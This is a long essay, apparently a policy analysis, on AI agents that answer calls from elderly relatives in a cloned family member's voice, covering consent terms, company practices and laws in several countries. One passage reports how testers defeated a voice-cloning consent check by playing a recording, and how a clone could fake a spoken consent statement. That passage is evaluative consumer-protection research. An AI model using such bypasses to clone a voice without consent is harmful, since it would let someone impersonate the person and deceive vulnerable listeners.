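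The agreement should name one recipient and record what she will be told about the voice. Paul may be happy for his mother to hear his clone, but not for his aunt or his ex-wife to hear it. The *Terms of use* (2026) of SeniorsLink, a companion app for older people, require customers to affirm that they are not trying to make the recipient believe the AI is the donor. KindredMind lets the family decide what to tell the recipient, so a donor there should ask what they plan to say.

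SeniorsLink's example also suggests that such terms may not last. Its terms of 15 June 2026 offer a cloned voice from $24.99 a month, but SeniorsLink's *Privacy* (2026), dated the same day, describes cloning as "retired". Neither page explains what happened to the clones and consent videos that customers had already made.

Participants in Li and colleagues' study accepted small talk but not quarrels or serious decisions, which is a sensible starting point for limiting topics. Donors might also rule out money, medical advice and promises. They should also decide whether the companion may say "I love you". In the Boston document, one commenter whose partner has ALS and no longer says it wants to create the sentence in his voice and listen to it. Some donors would gladly allow that, while others would find it the worst sentence to leave to software. The hospital also suggests a simpler limit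 of allowing recorded messages but no new conversation.

Someone has to keep the family facts up to date, and that person partly decides what the donor's clone says. SeniorsLink lets several relatives contribute to one profile. If a shared profile like this used Paul's cloned voice, a cousin could enter that Paul is getting divorced, and Paul's mother would hear the news in his voice. One person should do the editing, and the donor should be able to see and delete anything about himself.

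A donor who has to answer for the agent's words needs to know what it said, but the recipient's half of the conversation is private. KindredMind gives the account holder a transcript. SeniorsLink keeps only a one-sentence summary, a note on mood and a distress flag, which protects the recipient's privacy better but leaves the donor unable to check what the agent said as him. A fair compromise would give the donor the agent's half of each call, with any promises marked, and leave out as much of the recipient's half as possible.

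Deleting the voice model matters more than deleting the donor's recording, which companies like to advertise, because the model can be used to generate any speech. Another company may also hold the model. Clone U, a small firm that makes voice clones and avatars, stores its clones with the voice company ElevenLabs and promises to delete them from both companies' systems within 30 days after the customer's access ends. It keeps the raw recordings for 90 days after delivery and records of consent for three years after deletion. ElevenLabs' *Privacy Policy* does not cover personal information that ElevenLabs collects through its business customers' services, so donors to those services have to rely on the smaller company's terms. If a larger firm buys SeniorsLink, the account and its data may move to the new owner. SeniorsLink would email the account holder, who may not be the donor.

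The donor should refuse permission to train other models, or at least give it separately. Deleting a recording doesn't remove its influence from a model that has already learned from it. SeniorsLink promises not to train AI models on families' voices. According to a ConductAtlas summary written by a language model, ElevenLabs may train on users' data unless they opt out in their account settings. This opt-out would be little help to a donor without an account.

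Withdrawing consent can also depend on the account holder. At KindredMind, the account holder can delete everything. SeniorsLink removes a deleted account from its live systems at once and from backups within 30 days. Neither describes a way for the relative to withdraw if someone else holds the account. Patchwork, a bedtime-story service, tells customers in its *Voice consent* rules to delete a voice if its owner withdraws, but this still relies on the customer. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* recommends that voice owners be able to track, update and retract their consent. To do this, the relative needs a direct link to the company, with a button that stops the voice.

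Lastly, the donor may fall ill or die. SeniorsLink gives some annual customers a refund when the recipient dies, but its terms don't cover the donor's illness or death. Boston Children's asks patients to name a custodian and to say separately what should happen if they lose capacity and if they die. It reviews these decisions every year and whenever the patient's health changes significantly. Nowaczyk-Basińska also told Reuters, in *How AI is changing the way we grieve* (2025), that consent should be a continuing process. A relative who donates a voice or face should have the first review after about a month, when they have seen some real calls.

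### How companies check consent, and how the checks fail

Many voice-cloning companies take the customer's word that they have the right to clone a voice. Consumer Reports tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with six products. Four of them (ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo) only required the investigators to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had this right, according to IT Brew (2025). Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* urges companies to add a technical check that the speaker has agreed.

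The other two companies, Resemble AI and Descript, had such checks. Resemble AI required live audio, but the investigators got past this by playing a recording from a computer, NBC Miami reports. Descript required the speaker to read a consent statement aloud. That is harder to fake, though someone could clone the voice on a service with weaker checks and have the clone read the statement. These tests date from early 2025 or before, and the companies may have tightened their rules since.

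Relatives can get past weak checks more easily than most people because they already have the recordings. Reuters describes a man who uploaded a single voice note from his late father to ElevenLabs and could generate new messages within minutes. A sister could do the same with a message from her living brother. She might tick the consent box in good faith because he once said over dinner that it sounded like a nice idea.

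A stronger check compares two recordings. *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish speech system, requires a live reading for its "professional" clones and matches the speaker to the uploaded voice. Software for this reduces each recording to a list of numbers that describe the voice and measures how close the two lists are. Someone has to set the threshold for a match. A strict threshold may reject the real donor when he has a cold, and a loose one may accept a brother who sounds like him. A good clone could also pass. Alania-2's quicker "instant" clones skip the match, and the developers acknowledge that the user's own statement is then the only safeguard against misuse.

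Reuters reports that Eternos, the company that copied Michael Bommer, has clients record their voice twice as verification and refuses to copy anyone who cannot give permission. If Eternos compares the two recordings, it can tell that they probably come from the same speaker, but it needs other evidence of who that speaker is. A fraudster with a clone could supply both recordings. SeniorsLink asked for consent on camera and kept the video as proof. The video also records the person's face, but it cannot show who was behind the camera.

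These methods check whose voice it is or whether the donor said yes, but he can pass every one without understanding what he has agreed to. A company could improve on them cheaply by calling the donor on his own phone, without the arranger, and playing him several of the clone's replies to a confused parent before asking whether he approves it. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* proposes a "voice consent gate", which lets a model clone a voice only after the speaker has said that they consent. This safeguard would be more useful if the donor heard the clone before giving consent.

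### When it is hard to say no

An exhausted carer who clones her own voice usually hasn't been pressured by anyone else. Thomas, for example, is an only child whose mother raised her alone, and the pressure she describes is her own guilt about missed calls. Such guilt doesn't make her consent invalid. People agree to surgery because the alternative is worse, and we don't think their surgeons wrong them. But tired people skim the terms, and relief in the first week can make it hard to think about the sixth month. A trial that ends unless the carer renews it would suit her better than a subscription that continues until she remembers to cancel.

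The child who lives far away is in a different position, because someone is asking him. If it is the sister who does all the caring, "You can't be here, so at least lend us your voice" is difficult to refuse. His guilt may be justified, and he may well owe her something, but that doesn't mean he owes her his voice. He could ring at a fixed hour every evening, pay for a carer at weekends, or record real messages, which SeniorsLink still allows. His sister should offer him these options in the same conversation, and he should keep his say in their mother's care if he refuses. Finding donors was the main obstacle in Noufi and Ravi's pilot, and any service with that problem will be tempted to have relatives persuade them.

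When siblings disagree, they may be arguing about two different decisions. Only the donor can consent to the use of his voice, and his siblings can't overrule a refusal. Whether their mother should hear a clone at all is a decision about her care, which belongs to her if she can make it and otherwise to whoever has authority to act for her. SeniorsLink accepts either a power of attorney or next of kin acting under local law, but this doesn't settle what happens when three children all count as next of kin and one objects. The objector deserves a proper hearing, especially if he visits often, because he will have to decide what to say when his mother tells him that Paul rang.

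Services differ on whether grandchildren can donate their voices. Patchwork bans children's voice samples. FamilyAgent, which offers cloned voices for family reminders, accepts donors under 13 if a parent consents and the child assents. A nine-year-old can tell whether he wants to help his grandmother, but he can hardly judge the implications of a company holding a working copy of his voice. The parent who consents for him may also be the one who wants the grandmother's calls answered. The clone will still sound nine when he is thirteen, so his grandmother may find his real voice strange. A child can record a song or a message himself, and that should be enough for most families. A 17-year-old might reasonably decide more, with advice from an adult other than the person arranging the clone.

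A care home that proposes a clone has power over the family, even if nobody mentions it. It also has its own interest in the clone, since an agent can occupy residents when staff are short, as Blick reports of Livana. Relatives might fear that refusing would make them look difficult, or that their mother would wait longer for help. The home should tell them in writing that her care doesn't depend on their answer, and offer the same service in a stock voice. It should also apply Boston Children's device rule to its shared phones. Boston Children's won't normally put a patient's clone on a device that the patient doesn't own and control, but it may make an exception if the patient or a delegate agrees in writing to return the device afterwards so that the clinic can remove the voice.

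### A son changes his mind

Paul lives in Melbourne. His sister Claire looks after their mother, Joan, who has dementia. With Paul's permission, Claire set up an agent that answers Joan's calls in his voice. Joan calls about 15 times a day. After eight months, an aunt congratulates Paul on moving back home. He has no plans to move back, and he tells Claire he wants the clone gone.

Paul can withdraw his permission without proving that the voice did any harm. Permission to speak as someone lasts only as long as that person gives it, whatever the law adds. Claire might answer that Joan now depends on the voice, and that Paul helped to bring this about. She would be partly right, because a person who lets others come to rely on him usually owes them some help when he stops. But Paul can help without letting the voice keep saying things he never said. Joan needs an answer when she is frightened,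 and she needs her son to stay in touch, but neither need entitles her to an imitation of him.

So Claire and the company owe Paul a prompt end to the voice, deletion of every copy, and a list of what the agent promised or announced in his name. They don't owe him Joan's side of the calls. They owe Joan a phone line that never goes dead, an honest voice on it, and someone who watches how she takes the change. The following order gives both of them most of this:

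1. Claire arranges the replacement first. It can be a person or an openly artificial helper in a stock voice, on the same number. She rings it herself to make sure that it works. This should take hours, and she tells Paul when the switch will happen.
2. The voice changes that day. After a donor's death, a family might let the agent stop claiming to be the donor first and change its voice later. Here that gentler route would mean using Paul's voice after he has withdrawn it, so it needs his fresh consent.
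3. Paul rings Joan that evening, if he is willing, and tells her that he is still in Melbourne. He may decline, and his withdrawal doesn't depend on the call.
4. Claire goes through the agent's half of the transcripts for other promises. The family keeps the ones it can and corrects the rest in person.
5. The company deletes the clone, has its supplier do the same, and confirms both to Paul in writing, with a date for the backups. It keeps a record of when he agreed and when he withdrew.
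6. For the next two weeks, Claire or a nurse notes how often Joan rings and how upset she is.

When Joan asks for Paul, the helper can say that he isn't on this line and that it will tell him she rang, but it must then pass the message on. If she is badly distressed, Claire can ask the doctor to check for pain or illness, arrange more help in the evenings, and ask Paul whether he would record a few messages himself. Claire should be slow to clone her own voice instead, because she would be deciding under great strain. Joan may still have a hard fortnight, and the others should tell Paul so without using it as an argument for turning his cloned voice back on.

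If Claire refuses or keeps putting it off, Paul should be able to go to the company directly. The company may hesitate to cut off a vulnerable customer's phone line at his request, since he isn't the account holder. It can keep the line open if it has built the agent so that a stock voice can take over at once.

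## The law on copying a person's voice and face

If Claire and the company both ignored Paul's withdrawal, he would need a legal claim to make them stop. Whether he had one would depend heavily on where everyone lived. In the United States, he would probably look first to the right of publicity, which lets people control certain uses of their name, voice and likeness. There is no federal right of publicity (National Law Review), and not every state has one.

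The details vary by state, but someone who sues generally has to show that people can identify her, that the defendant used her voice or likeness, and that she did not consent. Many states also require a commercial purpose, such as advertising. Families who clone a relative's voice or face usually aren't selling anything, so whether the relative has a claim often depends on this requirement.

### How a voice came to be protected

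In 1985 the Ford Motor Company and its advertising agency, Young & Rubicam, made a series of television commercials with songs from the seventies. The agency tried to hire the original singers and used sound-alikes for the ten songs where it failed. After Bette Midler's manager turned the agency down, it hired Ula Hedwig, who had been one of Midler's backup singers for ten years, and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Several people who heard the commercial thought Midler was singing.

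Copyright did not help Midler, because the agency had a licence for the song and copyright does not cover a voice. California's statute on the use of a person's voice did not help her either, because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), Judge John Noonan nevertheless sent her case to trial under common law, the law that judges develop from case to case. He asked why the agency would have told Hedwig to imitate Midler if it did not value Midler's voice. He also observed that "a friend is at once known by a few words on the phone".

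Noonan's rule is much narrower than that remark. It applies when someone deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. It does not protect a daughter whose voice is known mainly to her father and her colleagues. Noonan's reading of the statute also leaves the status of voice clones unclear. A Californian donor could argue that a clone made from her own recordings is her voice, and the company could reply that it is an imitation, like Hedwig's.

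### Lehrman v. Lovo

New York's Civil Rights Law bars the use of a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. The state added voices to the law in 1995, according to Right of Publicity Roadmap's *New York*, long before voice cloning became cheap. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.*, Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025) had to decide whether the law covers cloned voices.

Anonymous clients on the freelance site Fiverr paid two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, $1,200 and $400 respectively for recordings. The clients told Lehrman that his recordings were for academic research only, and Sage that hers were test scripts for internal use. According to the actors' lawsuit, the clients worked for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices, and Lovo later sold clones of the actors' voices under the names Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. The actors found out when they heard a podcast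 narrated in what sounded like Lehrman's voice.

Lovo argued that New York's older law must exclude replicas of the living, because the state has a separate provision on digital replicas of the dead. Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had already treated a recognisable computer-made image as a portrait, and he saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly. Lovo also could not avoid the older law by giving the clones invented names. He thought copying by AI might be especially harmful, since a short sample can yield a clone that can be made to say anything indefinitely.

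Two parts of the ruling matter for donors who aren't actors. A New York claim normally expires one year after the first publication, but Oetken thought that new clips might restart that period, because the software kept producing speech the actors had never recorded. A cloned-relative agent also produces new speech on every call. He also let the actors sue for breach of contract based on their chat messages with the anonymous clients. If a daughter writes to a company that it may use her voice only for calls to her father, and it agrees in writing before she records anything, she may well have a contract on those terms.

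Copyright law helped the actors much less. Sage could sue over a clip of her actual recording that Lovo had played in a presentation, but not over new sentences in her cloned voice, because American copyright law lets people imitate the sounds on a recording. Oetken dismissed the claim that training the software had infringed copyright because the actors had not explained how training works, but he let them try again. These rulings came before any trial, so he assumed that the actors' account was true and decided only which claims could go ahead.

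### Tennessee, and laws written for performers

The Tennessee General Assembly went further in its *Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act of 2024* (2024), known as the ELVIS Act, which has been in force since July 2024. The Act gives every individual a property right in their voice and defines "voice" to include a simulation, which settles in Tennessee the question Noonan left open in California.

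Under the earlier Tennessee law, a person could sue over advertising, merchandise and fundraising. The ELVIS Act adds liability for anyone who makes a person's voice available to the public, knowing the person has not authorised it. Right of Publicity Roadmap notes that this applies whether or not the use is commercial. But a phone call to one man with dementia is unlikely to count as making the voice available to the public.

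Another clause may fit such a call better. It covers anyone who makes available software or a service whose primary purpose is to produce one particular person's voice, again knowing that she has not authorised it. It omits the words "to the public". An agent that speaks only as somebody's daughter arguably has that primary purpose, unlike a general cloning program. This argument rests on the wording alone, and a court might think that the legislature had celebrity voice generators in mind.

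New York and California also have laws on contracts for digital replicas, the legal term for computer-made imitations of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. Under both New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025) and Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927*, which gives the Californian text, a clause allowing such a replica is unenforceable if it fails in all of these ways:

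- The replica would do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- The contract doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms.
- The person had neither a lawyer nor a union agreement covering digital replicas.

California makes an exception for uses that fit the rest of the contract and the kind of performance the person recorded, as the Daily Journal's *California enacts new protections against digital replicas created by generative artificial intelligence* explains. Perkins Coie, an American law firm, says actors' worries about being replaced prompted the law. Both laws apply to contracts for "personal or professional services", so in practice they mostly protect performers. A daughter's clone takes calls she would otherwise have answered herself, but she is the company's customer and nobody has hired her to talk to her father, so she can't rely on either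 law. Any fair agreement would still describe the uses specifically. California's other replica law of 2024 and New York's provision on the dead don't help a living donor.

### The federal NO FAKES bill

Congress has been considering the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would create a nationwide right but has not become law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June 2026, as Donaldson (2026) reports for the law firm Holland & Knight. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

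The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as amended in committee, would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance. A living person could license this right but not sell it outright, and creditors could not take it from them, even in bankruptcy. A licence would be valid only if it was in writing, described the intended uses in reasonably specific terms and lasted no more than ten years.

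The committee also changed who may sign the licence. The original text let an "authorized representative" sign for a living adult, but the amended text requires the adult's own signature. A husband with power of attorney therefore could not license the voice of a wife who had lost capacity. For donors under 18, a representative such as a parent could still sign, but a court would have to approve the licence, which would last at most five years and end no later than the donor's eighteenth birthday.

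Although the NO FAKES Act covers everyone, it would probably not reach most family clones. Like Tennessee's Act, it imposes liability for making a replica available "to the public", and its clause on software and services uses the same words. The defendant would also have to know that the replica was unauthorised, or have deliberately avoided finding out. According to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, the law would override future state laws on digital replicas, so states might be unable to fill the gap for private calls.

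### Countries that protect everyone's voice

Many other legal systems base protection on the person's dignity or privacy, and don't require the copy to be used in a sale or an advertisement. In France, Article 9 of the Civil Code gives everyone a right to respect for private life, and the courts protect both a person's image and their voice. The person doesn't have to be famous, so a grandson can object to a clone of himself just as a singer can.

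French criminal law addresses this situation unusually directly. Since an amendment in May 2024, it has been an offence to present AI-generated images or speech of a person to the public or to a third party without that person's consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled as artificial. A phone call to one listener is enough to meet the third-party condition. The consent required is that of the person imitated, so if Livana used Bastien's voice with his agreement, the call would not be an offence under this provision, even if his grandmother believed she was talking to him.

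German courts derive a general right of personality, which covers the voice, from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and free personal development. In 2025 a Berlin court ordered a YouTuber to pay a well-known dubbing actor for using an AI imitation of his voice in videos. The court based the amount on what a licence would have cost. That suits an actor but is a poor measure for ordinary people whose voices have no market price, and who would mostly want a court to order that the use stop.

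China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, bars people from making, using or publishing someone's image without consent, with some exceptions. It dropped an older requirement that the use be for profit, and it applies the rules on images to voices as far as they fit. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a voice actor whose recordings were used in a text-to-speech product. The company that had commissioned the recordings owned the copyright in them, but the court held that this did not entitle it to let others clone her voice.

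Denmark has instead used copyright law. The amendment its government proposed in 2025 protects everyone, famous or not, against realistic digital imitations of their appearance or voice until 50 years after their death. It covers only imitations made available to the public, so a clone that talks only to one parent would probably fall outside both the amendment and the American bill.

### Getting a voice model deleted

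A donor who wants the voice model deleted may do better with data-protection law, because it covers storing the data as well as using the voice.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers biometric data, including face scans and "voiceprints". A company must get a written release before it collects the data, and must destroy the data once the original purpose is fulfilled or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one without proving any further harm, which makes a claim worthwhile even for a donor who has lost no money.

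It is less clear whether a voice clone contains a voiceprint. The Act doesn't define "voiceprint", which usually means measurements that identify a speaker. Cloning software often computes similar measurements, but uses them to imitate the speaker instead of checking who she is. A donor would argue that the measurements are the same whatever the company does with them. The Act also sets a deadline for destroying voiceprints, but doesn't give her a right to have hers deleted whenever she asks.

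Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone who has consented to the use of her personal data can withdraw her consent at any time. The company must then erase the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. It normally has one month to respond. If it has passed the data on, for example to a larger supplier that stores its clones, it must usually tell the recipients about the erasure.

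In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a generative model fine-tuned on a person's recordings to mimic their voice cannot count as anonymous. This largely rules out the argument that a voice model is software and contains nobody's data. A company could still argue that it relies on its contract with the customer, not on consent, but that argument is weak if the donor isn't the customer, and weaker still once the contract has ended.

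### One family

Suppose Nina and her father, Walter, live in New York. Nina signs a licence that lets a company's AI agent answer Walter's calls in her cloned voice. Because she has consented in writing, she has no claim under the state's Civil Rights Law while the company keeps to the licence. If the agent discusses a topic the licence forbids, she can sue for breach of contract, but she may struggle to prove that the breach caused her any loss.

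The form of the donor's consent matters. If a provider treats a recording session as consent, as KindredMind does, the donor has arguably not consented in writing. The terms she accepts when she opens an account may count as written consent, but if somebody else holds the account, she may not have accepted any terms.

#### Theo uploads her voicemails

Suppose that Nina never agreed, and Theo made the clone from voicemails she had left him. Her claim against Theo is weak in New York, since he wanted to calm their father and wasn't advertising or trading. Her claim against the company is stronger because it charges money to speak in her voice. Oetken's list of what a claimant must show does not include the defendant's knowledge, so Theo's assurance to the company that she had agreed is not an obvious defence. It is uncertain whether the company used her voice "for purposes of trade", because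 Lovo offered its clones to every subscriber and promoted itself with them, whereas this company sells Nina's voice to one family that asked for it.

In Tennessee the company would be liable only if it knew that she had not authorised the clone. She should therefore start by writing to tell the company this, which would make it hard for it to claim later that it did not know. She would then have to persuade a court to apply the clause on software and services to a private phone line. In Illinois she could sue the company for never obtaining a release from her, if the court accepted that the clone involves a voiceprint.

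She would have a simpler case in much of Europe. French or German personality rights would support a claim against both Theo and the company, and she would not have to show that the use was for trade. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities, so it may not bind Theo, but the company could not use that exemption for its own processing.

#### The company uses her voice in an advertisement

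This is Nina's strongest case. Her licence covers calls to Walter, and an advertisement is the kind of use that New York's law was written to prevent. She can sue under the Civil Rights Law and for breach of contract, and in Tennessee she could use the ELVIS Act's rule on advertising. She doesn't need to be famous to sue, though her lack of fame will probably keep the damages low.

The company's best defence would be its own terms. If Nina accepted a sentence allowing it to use "content" for marketing, a court would have to decide whether she had consented in writing to the use of her voice in advertising. She may also have to sue quickly, because most of the year may have passed before she hears the advertisement. Oetken found no rule that would delay the start of the year until the victim discovers the use.

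#### She withdraws

After a year Nina asks the company to stop. New York's law requires consent before the first use but doesn't explain how to withdraw it, so whether she can stop the calls depends on her licence. If she can end it with a month's notice, any call in her voice after that month is both a breach of contract and a use without consent, and each new call may restart the time limit for suing. If she signed for a fixed five years, the company can argue that she is bound for the full term. NO FAKES would not change this much. It would cap the licence at ten years, and after the licence ended it would let the company keep using replicas already contained in a recording, as long as that use was consistent with the licence.

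Under the Chinese Civil Code, if a licence to use a relative's voice or face has no clear duration, either side can end it at any time with reasonable notice. If the licence has a fixed term, the relative can still end it early for a good reason, though she may have to compensate the company. Under the GDPR, she could withdraw her consent and request erasure on the same day. In any country, the hardest thing for her to get is proof that the company deleted the model.

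#### The company is sold

If a larger firm buys the company's shares, the company still exists, the licence continues, and Nina has no grounds to sue. If the firm buys only the assets, including the voice models, it also needs the licence. Well-drafted terms will state whether the licence can pass to a buyer. If they don't, Nina can argue that she chose whom to trust with her voice and that nobody else may take over her permission. American courts often accept that argument for personal licences, but not always.

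If a company licensed to clone a person's voice is sold or goes bankrupt, the NO FAKES bill would prevent the buyer from becoming the owner of her right to her voice, but the bill's ban does not clearly cover the licence to use it. Illinois's biometric law bars companies from selling or otherwise profiting from a voiceprint, which could complicate the sale if the clone contains one. In Europe, the buyer would have to tell her who now holds her data and could not simply put it to an unrelated use. A licence that names its purpose helps her in all these places. For example, a licence to answer a relative's calls in her voice does not let the buyer use it to read bedtime stories to strangers' children.

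### The person on the other end of the line

All the legal claims in Nina's story are hers. The right of publicity and personality rights protect people from being imitated without their consent. If Nina gives valid consent and the company stays within the limits of that consent, most of those claims disappear.

Walter has no rights over his daughter Nina's voice. If she signs a careful licence and the company keeps to it, he cannot sue under the law on copying voices, even if he spends two years believing that she answers every call. He may have data-protection rights over recordings or transcripts of his own words, and he could object if the company put his own voice in an advertisement.

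## Rules that protect the person who listens

Walter cannot use his daughter's rights over her voice, but some newer laws protect people who talk to an AI, whoever it sounds like. Most of these laws require the company to tell listeners that they aren't talking to a human. This notice helps far less if the listener forgets it before the call ends. Only China's regulators appear to have drafted a ban on imitating an older listener's relatives, and they dropped it before the rules took effect.

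### China's draft and final rules

On 27 December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. Article 13 bars providers from simulating the relatives of elderly users, or people with "specific relationships" to those users, according to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

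This article would have banned a cloned-relative agent for an older parent even if her son had agreed to the copying and she knew about the AI and wanted the calls. The ban would have applied to an open service such as A.I.ways Call as well as to the Shandong family's secret one. Chinese law generally counts people as elderly from the age of 60, so the ban would have covered a healthy woman of 61 but not a woman of 55 with early-onset dementia. The draft was more lenient about children, since Article 12 would have let a company offer a minor an emotional companion if a guardian explicitly consented.

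The final Measures, which five government departments published on 10 April 2026 and which have been in force since 15 July, reverse this. The law firm City-Yuwa has translated them into Japanese, and an English summary, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), agrees with its version on both of these articles:

- **Article 14** bars providers from offering minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships. A guardian's consent makes no difference to this ban. It matters only for other humanlike services, which children under 14 may use if a parent or guardian agrees.
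- **Article 15** requires providers to guide elderly users towards healthy use, display safety risks prominently, respond promptly to questions and requests for help, and protect users' legal rights. It does not stop a company from copying a son's voice for his mother.

Xin Yanyan of Fudan University, who compares Chinese and American rules in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), records both changes in footnotes but doesn't explain them. Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) reports the regulator's stated aims, which include healthy development of the industry, national security and the protection of citizens' rights. These aims are too general to explain the changes.

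The lawyers Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, see the final rules for older people as a balance between encouragement and constraint. Article 6 encourages companies to expand companionship for the elderly, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports. But the draft also encouraged such companionship while banning imitations of relatives, so this cannot be the whole explanation. We can only guess at the other reasons. The regulators may have decided that a ban based on age would overrule too many people who can decide for themselves, and companies may also have lobbied against it.

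Older users lost a second protection. The draft banned services involving false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour, which could have covered a clone that tells a mother her son will visit on Sunday. The final list of banned activities omits false promises but includes excessive flattery that makes users emotionally dependent and damages their real relationships. Providers also may not make replacing social contact a goal of the service.

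The Measures also have no rules specifically for dementia. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *Precise Regulation in the Field of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services and Its Achievement*, criticise the Measures for sorting users by age alone. They propose special protection for people with intellectual disabilities or mental health problems. Each of these users would name a contact person, whose consent the company would need before providing emotional companionship. The company would also assess each user's risk before turning on its most immersive features, and repeat the assessment if the user's behaviour changed.

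This proposal would protect a 55-year-old woman with dementia and let a healthy 61-year-old woman choose for herself. But the contact person would often be the daughter whose voice the company had copied, so the proposal would work better if it required a contact who had neither supplied the voice nor arranged the companion.

### A copy of a child's own mother

The Measures don't define "virtual relative", so it is unclear whether Article 14 covers a copy of a real parent who has agreed to be copied. A company could argue that the term means an invented relative, since it appears beside "virtual partner", and that a service that copies a boy's travelling mother doesn't give him a new relative. The company could add that the draft banned simulating an elderly user's relatives, which plainly included real people, and that the regulators chose different words for children.

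The company would probably be safer following the opposite reading. The copy is virtual whether or not it is modeled on a real person, and a child could become more attached to it because it sounds like his mother. Article 14 also has no exception for a virtual relative that a parent has consented to. A firm like Super Brain, which has sold copies of living parents to families, would therefore take a serious risk by offering them to children in China now.

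The Measures cover only services offered to the public that provide continuing emotional interaction. A father who builds a copy of himself at home isn't offering a service to the public, although the company whose tools he uses may be. A cloned voice that reads a fixed bedtime story probably falls outside the Measures as well.

*China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a test that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing proposed for the harder cases. A dialogue would count as emotional interaction if it meets two of three criteria: the system recognises emotions, it adapts its replies to them, and it has a structured empathetic style. An audiobook in a mother's voice would meet at most one of these, while an agent that notices a child is sad and comforts him would meet all three.

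### Closures, fines and digital humans

Large companies began withdrawing companion features before the rules took effect. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, reports that ByteDance told users of its app Doubao on 3 July that it would withdraw their custom agents on 15 July. Alibaba announced on 4 July that it would disable Qwen's humanlike and user-created agents on 10 July. Qwen's users lost their agents' settings and past conversations. Tencent had already removed the companion feature from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June, according to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors*. Doubao's users could move their data to a sister app. The companies behind several other chatbots reported an influx of new users and began to check identities.

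These features let people create all kinds of characters, and neither Stanciuc nor Sixth Tone reports that a cloned-relative service closed. But the closures show how quickly a family could lose such a service. A company that closes must tell its users in advance if it can, but this notice would do little to help a mother who thinks the agent is her son.

The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can fine a company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,500 to $15,000) if it refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one. The maximum doubles if the violation harms someone's life or health. A company charging Super Brain's prices could earn most of 100,000 yuan in a year from one family that called every day. Regulators can also order a company to stop the service, which is probably a stronger deterrent.

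A separate draft on digital humans, open for comment until 6 May 2026, covers the use of a person's identity. According to Duan and colleagues, a company would need a person's separate consent to build a digital human from their sensitive personal information, and would have to remove it if they withdrew consent. GDN Online reports that the draft would also bar digital humans from offering virtual intimate relationships to anyone under 18.

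The draft requires a label containing the words "digital human" to stay visible throughout. On a video call, the label could remind a woman who had forgotten an opening announcement, if she could read it and connect it with the face. On a phone call, the only equivalent would be repeated spoken notices, which could distress her.

### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act does not ban imitations of relatives, but since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to design AI systems that talk directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The requirement does not apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, but it is not obvious when the AI speaks with a good clone of a daughter's voice.

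The person who talks to the AI must get this information clearly, no later than her first interaction, so a paragraph in her daughter's contract is not enough. The Act's preamble adds that companies should take age and disability into account if they intend their systems for people in those groups. But the Act doesn't expressly require them to repeat the notice, so a woman who forgets it after her first call might never hear it again.

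Article 50 also requires any person or organisation that uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The definition of a deepfake includes audio that resembles an existing person and would falsely seem authentic, so it covers a clone of Bastien's voice. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are exempt, which includes a daughter who sets up a clone at home but not a care home that uses one in its work. If Livana copies Bastien's voice, La Septfontoise should tell Mme R. that the voice is artificial.

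In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems and giving companies with existing systems more time to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. It did not propose delaying the requirement to tell people that they are talking to an AI or the requirement to disclose deepfakes.

A stricter provision, Article 5, has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if three things are true:

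1. The system exploits that vulnerability.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort the person's behaviour materially.
3. This causes significant harm to that person or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Dementia can clearly make someone vulnerable in this sense. A clone that persuades a woman to transfer her savings would probably meet all three conditions. A clone might also meet them if it leads her to believe she has told her son about her chest pain, she then doesn't seek help, and the company could have foreseen this. A call that only calms her would be much harder to ban, even if she believes throughout that her son is calling. Geopolitechs writes that a companion designed to hook its users would clearly be illegal in the EU, but the need to show significant harm makes this less certain.

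According to the Act's preamble, the ban should also not affect lawful psychological treatment that meets medical standards, for example with the explicit consent of the patient or her legal representative. A memory clinic might rely on this to use a clone as therapy, but it would be harder for a company that sells phone calls directly to families.

### California and New York

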